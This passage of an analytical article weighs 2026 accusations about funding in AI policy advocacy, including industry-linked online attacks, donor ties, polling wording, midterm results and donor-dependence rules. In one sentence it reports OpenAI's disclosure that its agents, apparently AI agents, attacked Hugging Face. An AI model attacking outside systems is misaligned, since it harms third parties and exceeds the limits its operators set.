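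Johnston concluded that accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry and political operatives had produced and amplified much of the material. He named Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action, the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, the anti-regulation group Alliance for the Future, and the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts. He wrote that "the accusation fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets."

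He acknowledged that a few of the accounts had uncertain links to the industry, and that other frequent posters had no known links at all, including some on the left who dismiss safety fears as industry hype. He also agreed that safety groups are well funded and deserve skepticism.

He looked for accounts that were pushing the attacks, so we can't tell from his figures what share of all critics had industry ties. Counting posts also gives most weight to people who post for a living. Suppose 1,000 people criticized safety groups over 20 days. If 30 of them worked in politics or the industry and posted ten times a day, they would write 6,000 posts. If the other 970 posted once each during that time, the 30 would have written 86% of the total, even if nobody had told them to post.

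The sudden rise isn't strong evidence of coordination either, because posts of every sort about AI safety probably rose after a thread with 173 million views. To show a coordinated campaign, Johnston would need evidence like the shared instructions, payments or tracked links that Model Republic found in its study of paid influencers.

### Innovation Council Action

Innovation Council Action is now the best-documented group in Johnston's account. It launched in March 2026 with Sacks's endorsement and promised to spend $100 million on the midterm elections. Hashim reports that the money never appeared. The group set up a political action committee, then dissolved it before it raised or spent anything.

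A Utah filing names three directors of the group. Mark Woolway is the president of Craft Ventures, and Brian Murray is its chief operating officer. The third, Chris Applegate, appears to be a political consultant who manages Vice President JD Vance's donor relations. The filing doesn't list Taylor Budowich, the group's public leader and a former White House deputy chief of staff, as a director.

Craft Ventures said that it did not donate to the group and was not involved in it, and that employees may serve on nonprofit boards in a personal capacity. Greg Brockman's gifts to Leading the Future also raise the question of whether a person's actions can be attributed to their employer. Two of the group's three board members are senior executives at Craft, which is a closer tie than one employee's donation, but this doesn't show that Craft funds the group, and the public still doesn't know who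 does.

The group became more active in the second half of 2026. It sponsored an AI policy event with Breitbart News in August, and its director of government affairs registered as a lobbyist in the fall. It regularly posts videos of Sacks and has repeated his warnings about regulatory capture. The group is directed by colleagues of Sacks, who had accused safety donors of manufacturing public opinion, and it does not name its own donors.

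### The Stanford Review's investigation

In late October, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) alleged a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. The article begins with OpenAI's disclosure in July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. A week later, 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI research. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, gave the letter "organizational support".

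That support is good evidence that the letter was organized, but so are most letters with 1,300 signatures. Wang's claim that there was a wider plan depends on the organizers' pasts. Page Hedley, a leader of Guidelight, spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and later worked at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund. But the fund collapsed in 2022, two years before Hedley joined Longview. Steven Adler, Guidelight's other leader, had worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes technological progress, so that job is weak evidence of a plan to slow AI down.

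Adler also donated to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which gets most of its money from Public First Action, a group that Anthropic helps fund. Wang presents this as a link between Adler and Anthropic. But Adler gave money to the PAC and did not receive any from it, and people who support the same candidates often give to the same committee. Anthropic also barred Public First Action from using Anthropic's donations in elections.

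The article also notes that Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced AI bills two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and that Anthropic ranks first or second among sources of their campaign money. Companies can't give directly to federal candidates, so such rankings count gifts from a company's employees and its political action committee. The money is a reason to look at what the bills would do for Anthropic, but it doesn't show that the company planned the bills' timing, since legislators often keep drafts ready for an event that draws attention to them.

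Wang found some of the evidence on Encode's website, which lists its financial supporters. A year earlier, OpenAI had cited incomplete disclosure as a reason to suspect Encode. Opponents can therefore attack a group for hiding its donors or use the names it discloses against it.

Little evidence suggests that anyone planned Coxon's part. The newsletter Interconnects describes him as having "stumbled into" the moment, unaware of what would follow. Fortune (2026) points instead to a shift in public opinion. Polls and tracking by three organizations found that opinion on data centers went from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. There was no such backlash when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton quit Google in 2023 to warn about AI. Disliking data centers isn't the same as fearing extinction, but it may have made people more willing to believe an insider's warning.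 Safety groups could also have prepared for such a moment without creating it.

The attacks on effective altruism do not seem to have calmed the public about AI. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, though one poll can't show whether the attacks changed that number. Johnston thinks the attacks have worked better on politicians and the White House, but Sacks and other officials were making the accusations themselves, so they may not have needed persuading.

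### Who pays for the reporting

The publications in this dispute have funders too. The Midas Project denies taking money from Musk, but that doesn't identify who funds it and its publication, Model Republic. Johnston also has a personal stake, since OpenAI subpoenaed him and Leading the Future's contractor appears to have used the fake news site he exposed. Transformer, which published Hashim's report, depends on Coefficient Giving, its main funder, which Sacks attacks. However, Transformer has also criticized Public First Action.

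The Washington Examiner belongs to a media company owned by the billionaire Philip Anschutz, and it sells sponsored articles. Foundation for Freedom Online solicits donations. The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper co-founded by the investor Peter Thiel, also asks its readers for donations. Sacks edited it as a student, and that history is a reason to read its attack on his opponents carefully. But it would be wrong to infer from his student job that he was involved in the article, just as it is wrong to infer a plot from Hedley's conference talk.

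An outlet's funding matters most where readers have to trust its judgment. Anyone can look up the Utah filing that Hashim cites, so who pays him matters little. Johnston sorted 10,000 posts and Wang selected old jobs, and both made many choices that readers can't easily see. Johnston could reduce the need for trust by publishing the posts and his sorting rules. Wang could check how many people who signed no letter have similar histories.

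### Grading the accusations

In the table, "documented" means records or the people involved confirm the accusation. "Inferred" means the evidence fits the accusation but also fits other explanations. "Unsupported" means the accusers have shown only a coincidence or a loose association.

| Accusation | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A few donors fund much of the AI safety field | Documented | Coefficient Giving publishes its grants and acknowledges its large share |
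| Those donors manufactured public distrust of AI | Unsupported | Sacks's poll comparison doesn't isolate the effect of their money |
| Anthropic backs regulation to hamper rivals | Inferred | It could gain from some rules, but its motive is unknown |
| Musk or Meta secretly funded OpenAI's nonprofit critics | Unsupported | The groups deny it, and no payment has come to light |
| OpenAI used subpoenas to intimidate critics | Inferred | The requests were very broad, but aggressive lawyers could explain them |
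| The dispute made the Midas Project hard to insure | Inferred | Only Johnston has described the refusals and their cause |
| Accounts tied to industry and the White House joined the September attacks | Documented | The accounts posted publicly, and many of their ties are known |
| Those accounts ran a coordinated campaign | Inferred | They could have reacted separately to the same events |
| Executives of Sacks's firm help direct Innovation Council Action | Documented | The Utah filing names them |
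| Sacks's firm funds Innovation Council Action | Unsupported | The firm denies it, and the filing lists directors, not donors |
| Anthropic's allies stand behind groups that warn about AI | Inferred | Some donors hold or held its shares, but that doesn't show the company directs the groups |
| Effective altruists planned the push for a slowdown | Inferred | Two nonprofits helped with the July letter, but the wider plan rests on old jobs and shared donors |
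| Coxon's resignation was part of that plan | Unsupported | No one has produced an instruction, payment or prior agreement |

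## Checking a claim against members and public opinion

Accusations about funding are hard to settle because most of them depend on what donors wanted, which outsiders usually have to guess. Without guessing at motives, outsiders can compare a group's positions with what people tell independent pollsters and how they vote. They can also check whether the people the group claims to speak for have any control over it.

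### How the question changes the answer

In an October 2026 NBC News poll, only 3% of voters chose AI data centers as the most important issue facing the country. In NBC's November exit poll, 56% said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) describes how commentators used the October poll to play down the issue, then uses the exit poll to argue that it mattered to voters.

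Both numbers can be right, because a voter can name only one top issue but can call several things major factors. If she thinks data centers have raised her electricity bill, she might tell the first pollster that her top concern is the cost of living. An advocacy organization can therefore quote whichever number suits it without saying anything false.

Answers also vary between pollsters with no stake in the result. In March 2026, 71% of Americans opposed "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence", according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. But Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) found 49% opposed to new local data centers in a survey that ended the same month. The 22-point gap is too large to be sampling error. Gallup's mention of AI may have increased opposition. Only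 about 2% of Gallup's respondents gave no opinion, so the gap could also arise if Annenberg's survey made it easier to stay neutral. Kennedy (2026), in *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative*, found that many people were unsure about data centers or unfamiliar with them. Wording probably affects those people most. The 48% who told Gallup they were strongly opposed are less likely to change their answer.

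A sponsor can choose wording that makes one answer easy. *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters taken a week after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, asked what they prioritized most on AI. Safety got 76% and innovation 12%, but respondents didn't have to say what they would give up for safety. The other side can do the same. Build American AI's letter to legislators asks them to "clear away unnecessary regulations", and a poll question in those words would probably win a large majority, since few people would defend regulations described as unnecessary. A fairer question would include a drawback with each answer, such as a safety test that delays new models by six months.

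Still, voters prefer safety even when some questions are worded against it. *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a poll that set safety measures against winning the AI race, the light-regulation coalition's own theme. Voters preferred safety by a wide margin.

Other pollsters can also get results similar to those that advocates cite. The poll that Anthropic cited with its first gift to Public First Action found that 69% of Americans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. Annenberg asked much the same question in the spring and the summer and got 68% both times. Estimates of how many people think AI is moving too fast vary more. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported half of voters in September, and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported 64%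 of Americans in October. A group that cites only the 64% is quoting the polls selectively.

### Does the poll match the group's position?

Even a well-worded poll supports a group only on the question people answered. When Gallup asked opponents of local data centers for their reasons, half mentioned the centers' use of resources such as water and energy. Others mentioned pollution, traffic or higher bills. Far fewer mentioned general worries about AI. An AI safety group that cites the 71% as support for a treaty on advanced AI would be claiming the backing of people who mostly opposed data centers for other reasons.

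Campaign Legal Center also reads too much into the same poll when it uses opposition to local data centers as evidence that AI donors are drowning out the public. Much of those donors' money is meant to influence federal and state rules for AI companies, and some of it supports stricter rules.

Opposition to local data centers can grow without a rise in support for more AI regulation. From March to July, that opposition rose from 49% to 61% in Annenberg's surveys, while the share who wanted more regulation of AI did not change.

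### The local votes in November

On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers. They went against data centers in all but one, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026), though Reason counted two exceptions. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Five Ohio communities, including Granville and Piqua, banned data centers outright, and four more banned those that use over 25 megawatts of power.

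In one respect these votes are better evidence than a poll, because residents were voting on a specific text and, unless the measure was only advisory, would have to live with the result. Anyone who campaigned for the ban in Piqua can say that most people who voted there agreed. But the 41 places were not a random sample, because a question about data centers is more likely to reach the ballot where many people are already angry about one. The Ohio results probably reflect wider opinion, since a state poll the month before found 71% in favor of a temporary ban on new construction.

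### Why the candidates' results are hard to read

Reading the congressional races in the same way would be a mistake, because voters were choosing a person and a party, and some of the AI-funded committees' advertisements never mentioned AI. This table counts the general-election candidates Gage names but leaves out Leading the Future's wins in safe seats.

| Network | Democrats it supported | Republicans it supported |
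|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 1 won, none lost | None won, 3 lost |
| Public First | 4 won, none lost | 1 won, 4 lost |

The two networks want different AI laws, yet the Democrats they backed all won and nearly all the Republicans they backed lost. Party explains this pattern much better than AI policy does, in a year when Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans. In Florida's 25th district, the networks backed opposing candidates. Democrat Jared Moskowitz, backed by Leading the Future, which favors light regulation, beat Republican Scott Singer, backed by Public First. His win is weak evidence that voters want light regulation of AI, especially since Ohio voters banned data centers on the same day.

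The committees' success in the primaries is no better as a test of public opinion. By early July, 25 of the 26 Leading the Future candidates whose primaries were over had won, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026). Public First Action had lost only one of its 11 races. Voters are unlikely to have been demanding both networks' policies. Both networks probably picked candidates who were likely to win anyway, a selection effect like the one in grantmaking. Some picks also had little to do with the network's cause. Hashim and Irwin report that Leading the Future spent money supporting Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, so a vote for him was not a vote against AI regulation.

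Two populist committees, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, spent against 10 candidates, and all 10 lost. The committees' lists add up to 11 because both include Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. Nine of the 10 were Republicans. If each of the nine had a 90% chance of losing without the committees' ads, all nine would have lost about 39% of the time (0.9⁹), assuming the races were independent. In a Democratic wave they aren't independent, which makes nine losses even less surprising. A wave doesn't explain the defeat of the tenth candidate, Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat from Los Angeles, but many things besides AI can decide a single race.

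Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans then known to have lost were "AI boosters" on its scorecard. That figure means little without the share of boosters among all House Republicans. If about 87% were boosters, chance alone would produce about 13 out of 15. The scorecard also shows a wide gap between the parties on data centers, so a swing against Republicans would have removed many supporters of data centers whatever voters thought of data centers.

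Comparisons within a party avoid some of this problem, and they suggest that AI mattered less. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republican voters did not want a data center in their area but voted Republican anyway. Reason, a libertarian magazine that likes data centers, notes that Democrats who featured them in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. It suggests that candidates of both parties had turned against data centers, so the issue did little to set Democrats apart. Democrats in difficult districts may also have been the most likely to run such ads.

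### How often advocacy groups agree with the public

Political scientists have compared groups' positions with public opinion on a larger scale. In one project, researchers took 50 questions from national opinion polls in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom, and recorded 771 positions that interest groups, companies and experts had taken on those questions. Only 54% of the positions matched the majority view.

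Public interest groups, such as environmental and consumer organizations, sided with the majority 78% of the time, compared with 45% for companies and 41% for business associations. This is a reason to be more doubtful when a business group says the public supports it. But all three types of group took both popular and unpopular positions, so anyone who wants to know whether the public supports a particular AI bill still has to look for a poll on it.

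These figures also can't show whether a group agrees with the public because it listened to people or because it spent years changing their minds.

Having members seems to help a group reflect public opinion. *Balancing constituency and congruence* (2021) examined 314 claims that Belgian interest groups made in the media about 58 issues. Citizen groups with formal members were more likely than business associations and similar groups to share the public's position, especially if they involved their members in advocacy. But having members doesn't guarantee that a group agrees with the public, because its members may want something that most people don't.

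Officials who hear mainly from business may misjudge the public. The political scientists Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes found that congressional staff who had more contact with mass-membership groups, relative to business groups, judged public opinion more accurately. Staff who already know their districts well may seek out such groups, so the contact may not be what makes them more accurate.

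### Who gets invited to the hearing

People judge a decision partly by which groups had a say in it. In 2019, researchers gave more than 9,000 people in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States short accounts of invented decisions on tax cuts for hybrid cars and limits on sugar in drinks. They varied which groups had testified and asked participants to rate how fair and democratic the process was on a five-point scale.

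Ratings were highest when business groups and environmental or consumer groups had testified in equal numbers. They fell by 0.33 points if the environmental or consumer groups dominated, by 0.49 if business did, and by almost a full point if neither side had testified. A decision that favored the underrepresented side generally did not make up for an unbalanced hearing. People who thought business groups were richer and less representative of society minded business dominance most. A follow-up, *Public opinion towards Interest groups* (Rasmussen and Reher, 2024), found that people with ties to groups that promote a cause were especially sensitive to how such groups were represented.

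This gives companies a reason to want allies whose names suggest they represent someone else. A hearing on chatbots with four company witnesses looks lopsided. If witnesses from groups named after parents replaced two of them, the hearing would look balanced, even if the same companies funded those groups. The experiments measured what people thought of a hearing, and people can be wrong about whom the witnesses represent.

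### Agreement is not authorization

CNBC reports that Leading the Future and Public First Action both support some safeguards, including protections for children online. Most parents presumably want such protections too. But agreeing with parents is not enough to represent them. If it were, both networks would represent the same parents, even while spending millions against each other in Manhattan.

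In that race, Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, who had helped lead the push for New York's RAISE Act, a law on advanced AI models. Leading the Future supported the final version of the act, while Bores had wanted a stronger one. A poll in which New Yorkers approved of the act would let both networks claim public support, so it would not show which one better represents the public.

Agreement with a group's position can also disappear without anyone at the group noticing. An organization that favored local data centers could have cited Annenberg's March survey to say that fewer than half of Americans opposed them. By July it could no longer make that claim, but the public had no power to change the organization's position or remove its leaders.

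### Members who can say no

People can correct a group only if they have some power inside it, and a membership figure doesn't show whether they do. Suppose a parents' group advertises 20,000 members, but only 3,000 of them pay the annual dues of $40 and only 600 voted in the last board election. Dues bring in $120,000, and a foundation gives another $480,000, which is 80% of the group's income.

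An election is stronger evidence that a group speaks for its members if someone ran against the board's candidates. It also matters whether members have ever changed the group's position. If they have never overruled the staff, they may be content, or they may have no practical way to do it.

Members' simplest power is to leave. In *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that public employees can't be forced to pay a union, so a public school teacher who dislikes the American Federation of Teachers' position on AI can stop paying dues. But she might lose legal help and other benefits, and few teachers would give those up over the union's position on AI. The economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups often keep members through benefits like these and lobby as a sideline. The union's membership is therefore strong evidence that teachers want a union, but much weaker evidence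 of what they think about AI. A vote by its convention delegates on an AI resolution would be better evidence of that.

Someone on Build American AI's list can leave by unsubscribing, but Transformer estimates that the group could replace her for about $1.20. Donors to its parent, the super PAC Leading the Future, are harder to replace. Hashim and Irwin report that, according to an aide, the investor Ron Conway regretted giving to the super PAC, which received no new donations from July through September.

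### Calculating the largest donor's share

You can calculate how much a group depends on its largest donor by dividing that donor's gifts by the group's total income. Leading the Future's election filings have enough detail for this. Its network raised about $76 million, of which Marc Andreessen gave $25 million, or 33%. His business partner, Ben Horowitz, gave the same amount, so together they provided 66%. Adding the Brockmans' $25 million brings the share to about 99%. The largest donor's share therefore depends on whom you count as one donor. Married couples and people who run a firm together should usually count as one.

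Anthropic provided at most about 40% of what Public First Action is known to have raised. Brad Carson told CNBC that employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X had also given to the group, so the AI industry's share is higher than Anthropic's, though nobody outside the group can say by how much.

Public tax returns generally don't name donors, but charities have to report a "public support percentage", which gives a rough idea of how much they rely on large donors. The percentage covers five years and counts each donor's gifts only up to 2% of the charity's total support. Suppose a charity received $10 million in that period: $7 million from one foundation, $1 million from another and $2 million in small gifts. It can count only $200,000 from each foundation, plus the $2 million in small gifts, which comes to $2.4 million, or 24%. A reader who sees only the 24% can work out that the other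 76% came from donors who each gave more than the 2% cap.

A low public support percentage is a good reason to ask a charity who its main donors are. A high percentage doesn't necessarily show broad support, because the cap usually doesn't apply to gifts that pass through another publicly supported charity. A foundation's money could look like broad public support if it arrives this way.

### Rules about whose money to take

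Some groups refuse money from certain sources. METR, for example, takes nothing from AI companies or their executives. A rule like this removes an obvious conflict of interest, but it can make a group more dependent on the donors who remain. If a group gets $3 million from a foundation, $2 million from companies and $1 million in small gifts, the foundation provides half its income. If the group gives up the company money and can't replace it, the foundation's share rises to 75%.

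A cap on gifts can prevent any one donor from dominating a group. AnthroPAC can accept no more than $5,000 a year from each Anthropic employee. If 1,000 employees gave the maximum, each would have provided only 0.1% of its $5 million, but every donor would still work for Anthropic. That is fine for a committee that openly belongs to a company's staff, but a parents' group would also need to limit the total from any one company's employees.

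Other groups, such as Encode, publish a list of their donors. These lists are most useful when they give amounts and dates, since a name alone doesn't show whether the donor gave $500 or half the budget.

A firewall is a rule that keeps donors out of particular decisions. The firewall at Common Sense Media's institute covers its ratings of AI products. To protect parents who rely on the group to bargain well, a firewall would also need to cover negotiations like the group's talks with OpenAI over the ballot measure.

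Most of these rules work better if the public knows about them, but disclosure can backfire. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess how much money was in a jar of coins they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had a closer look suggested a figure. The researchers paid some advisers when the guess was accurate and others when it was high, and told only some of the guessers about this conflict of interest. Advisers suggested about $16 on average when they had no conflict, $20 when they had an undisclosed one and $24 when the guesser knew about it. Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but by too little, and they earned less than guessers who didn't know.

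The advisers may have exaggerated to offset the discount they expected. They may also have felt that misleading people was acceptable once they had warned them. An advocacy group that prints its sponsor's name on every page could reason the same way. Officials who deal with the same lobbyists for years may be better at discounting what they hear than strangers looking at a jar, and lobbyists who exaggerate to them risk their reputations.

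In later experiments by Sunita Sah and Loewenstein, advisers who could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest were more likely to refuse it if they would have to disclose it. Disclosure may therefore help most where a group can afford to refuse the money, as METR has done. A front group can't refuse, because it would not exist without its sponsor.
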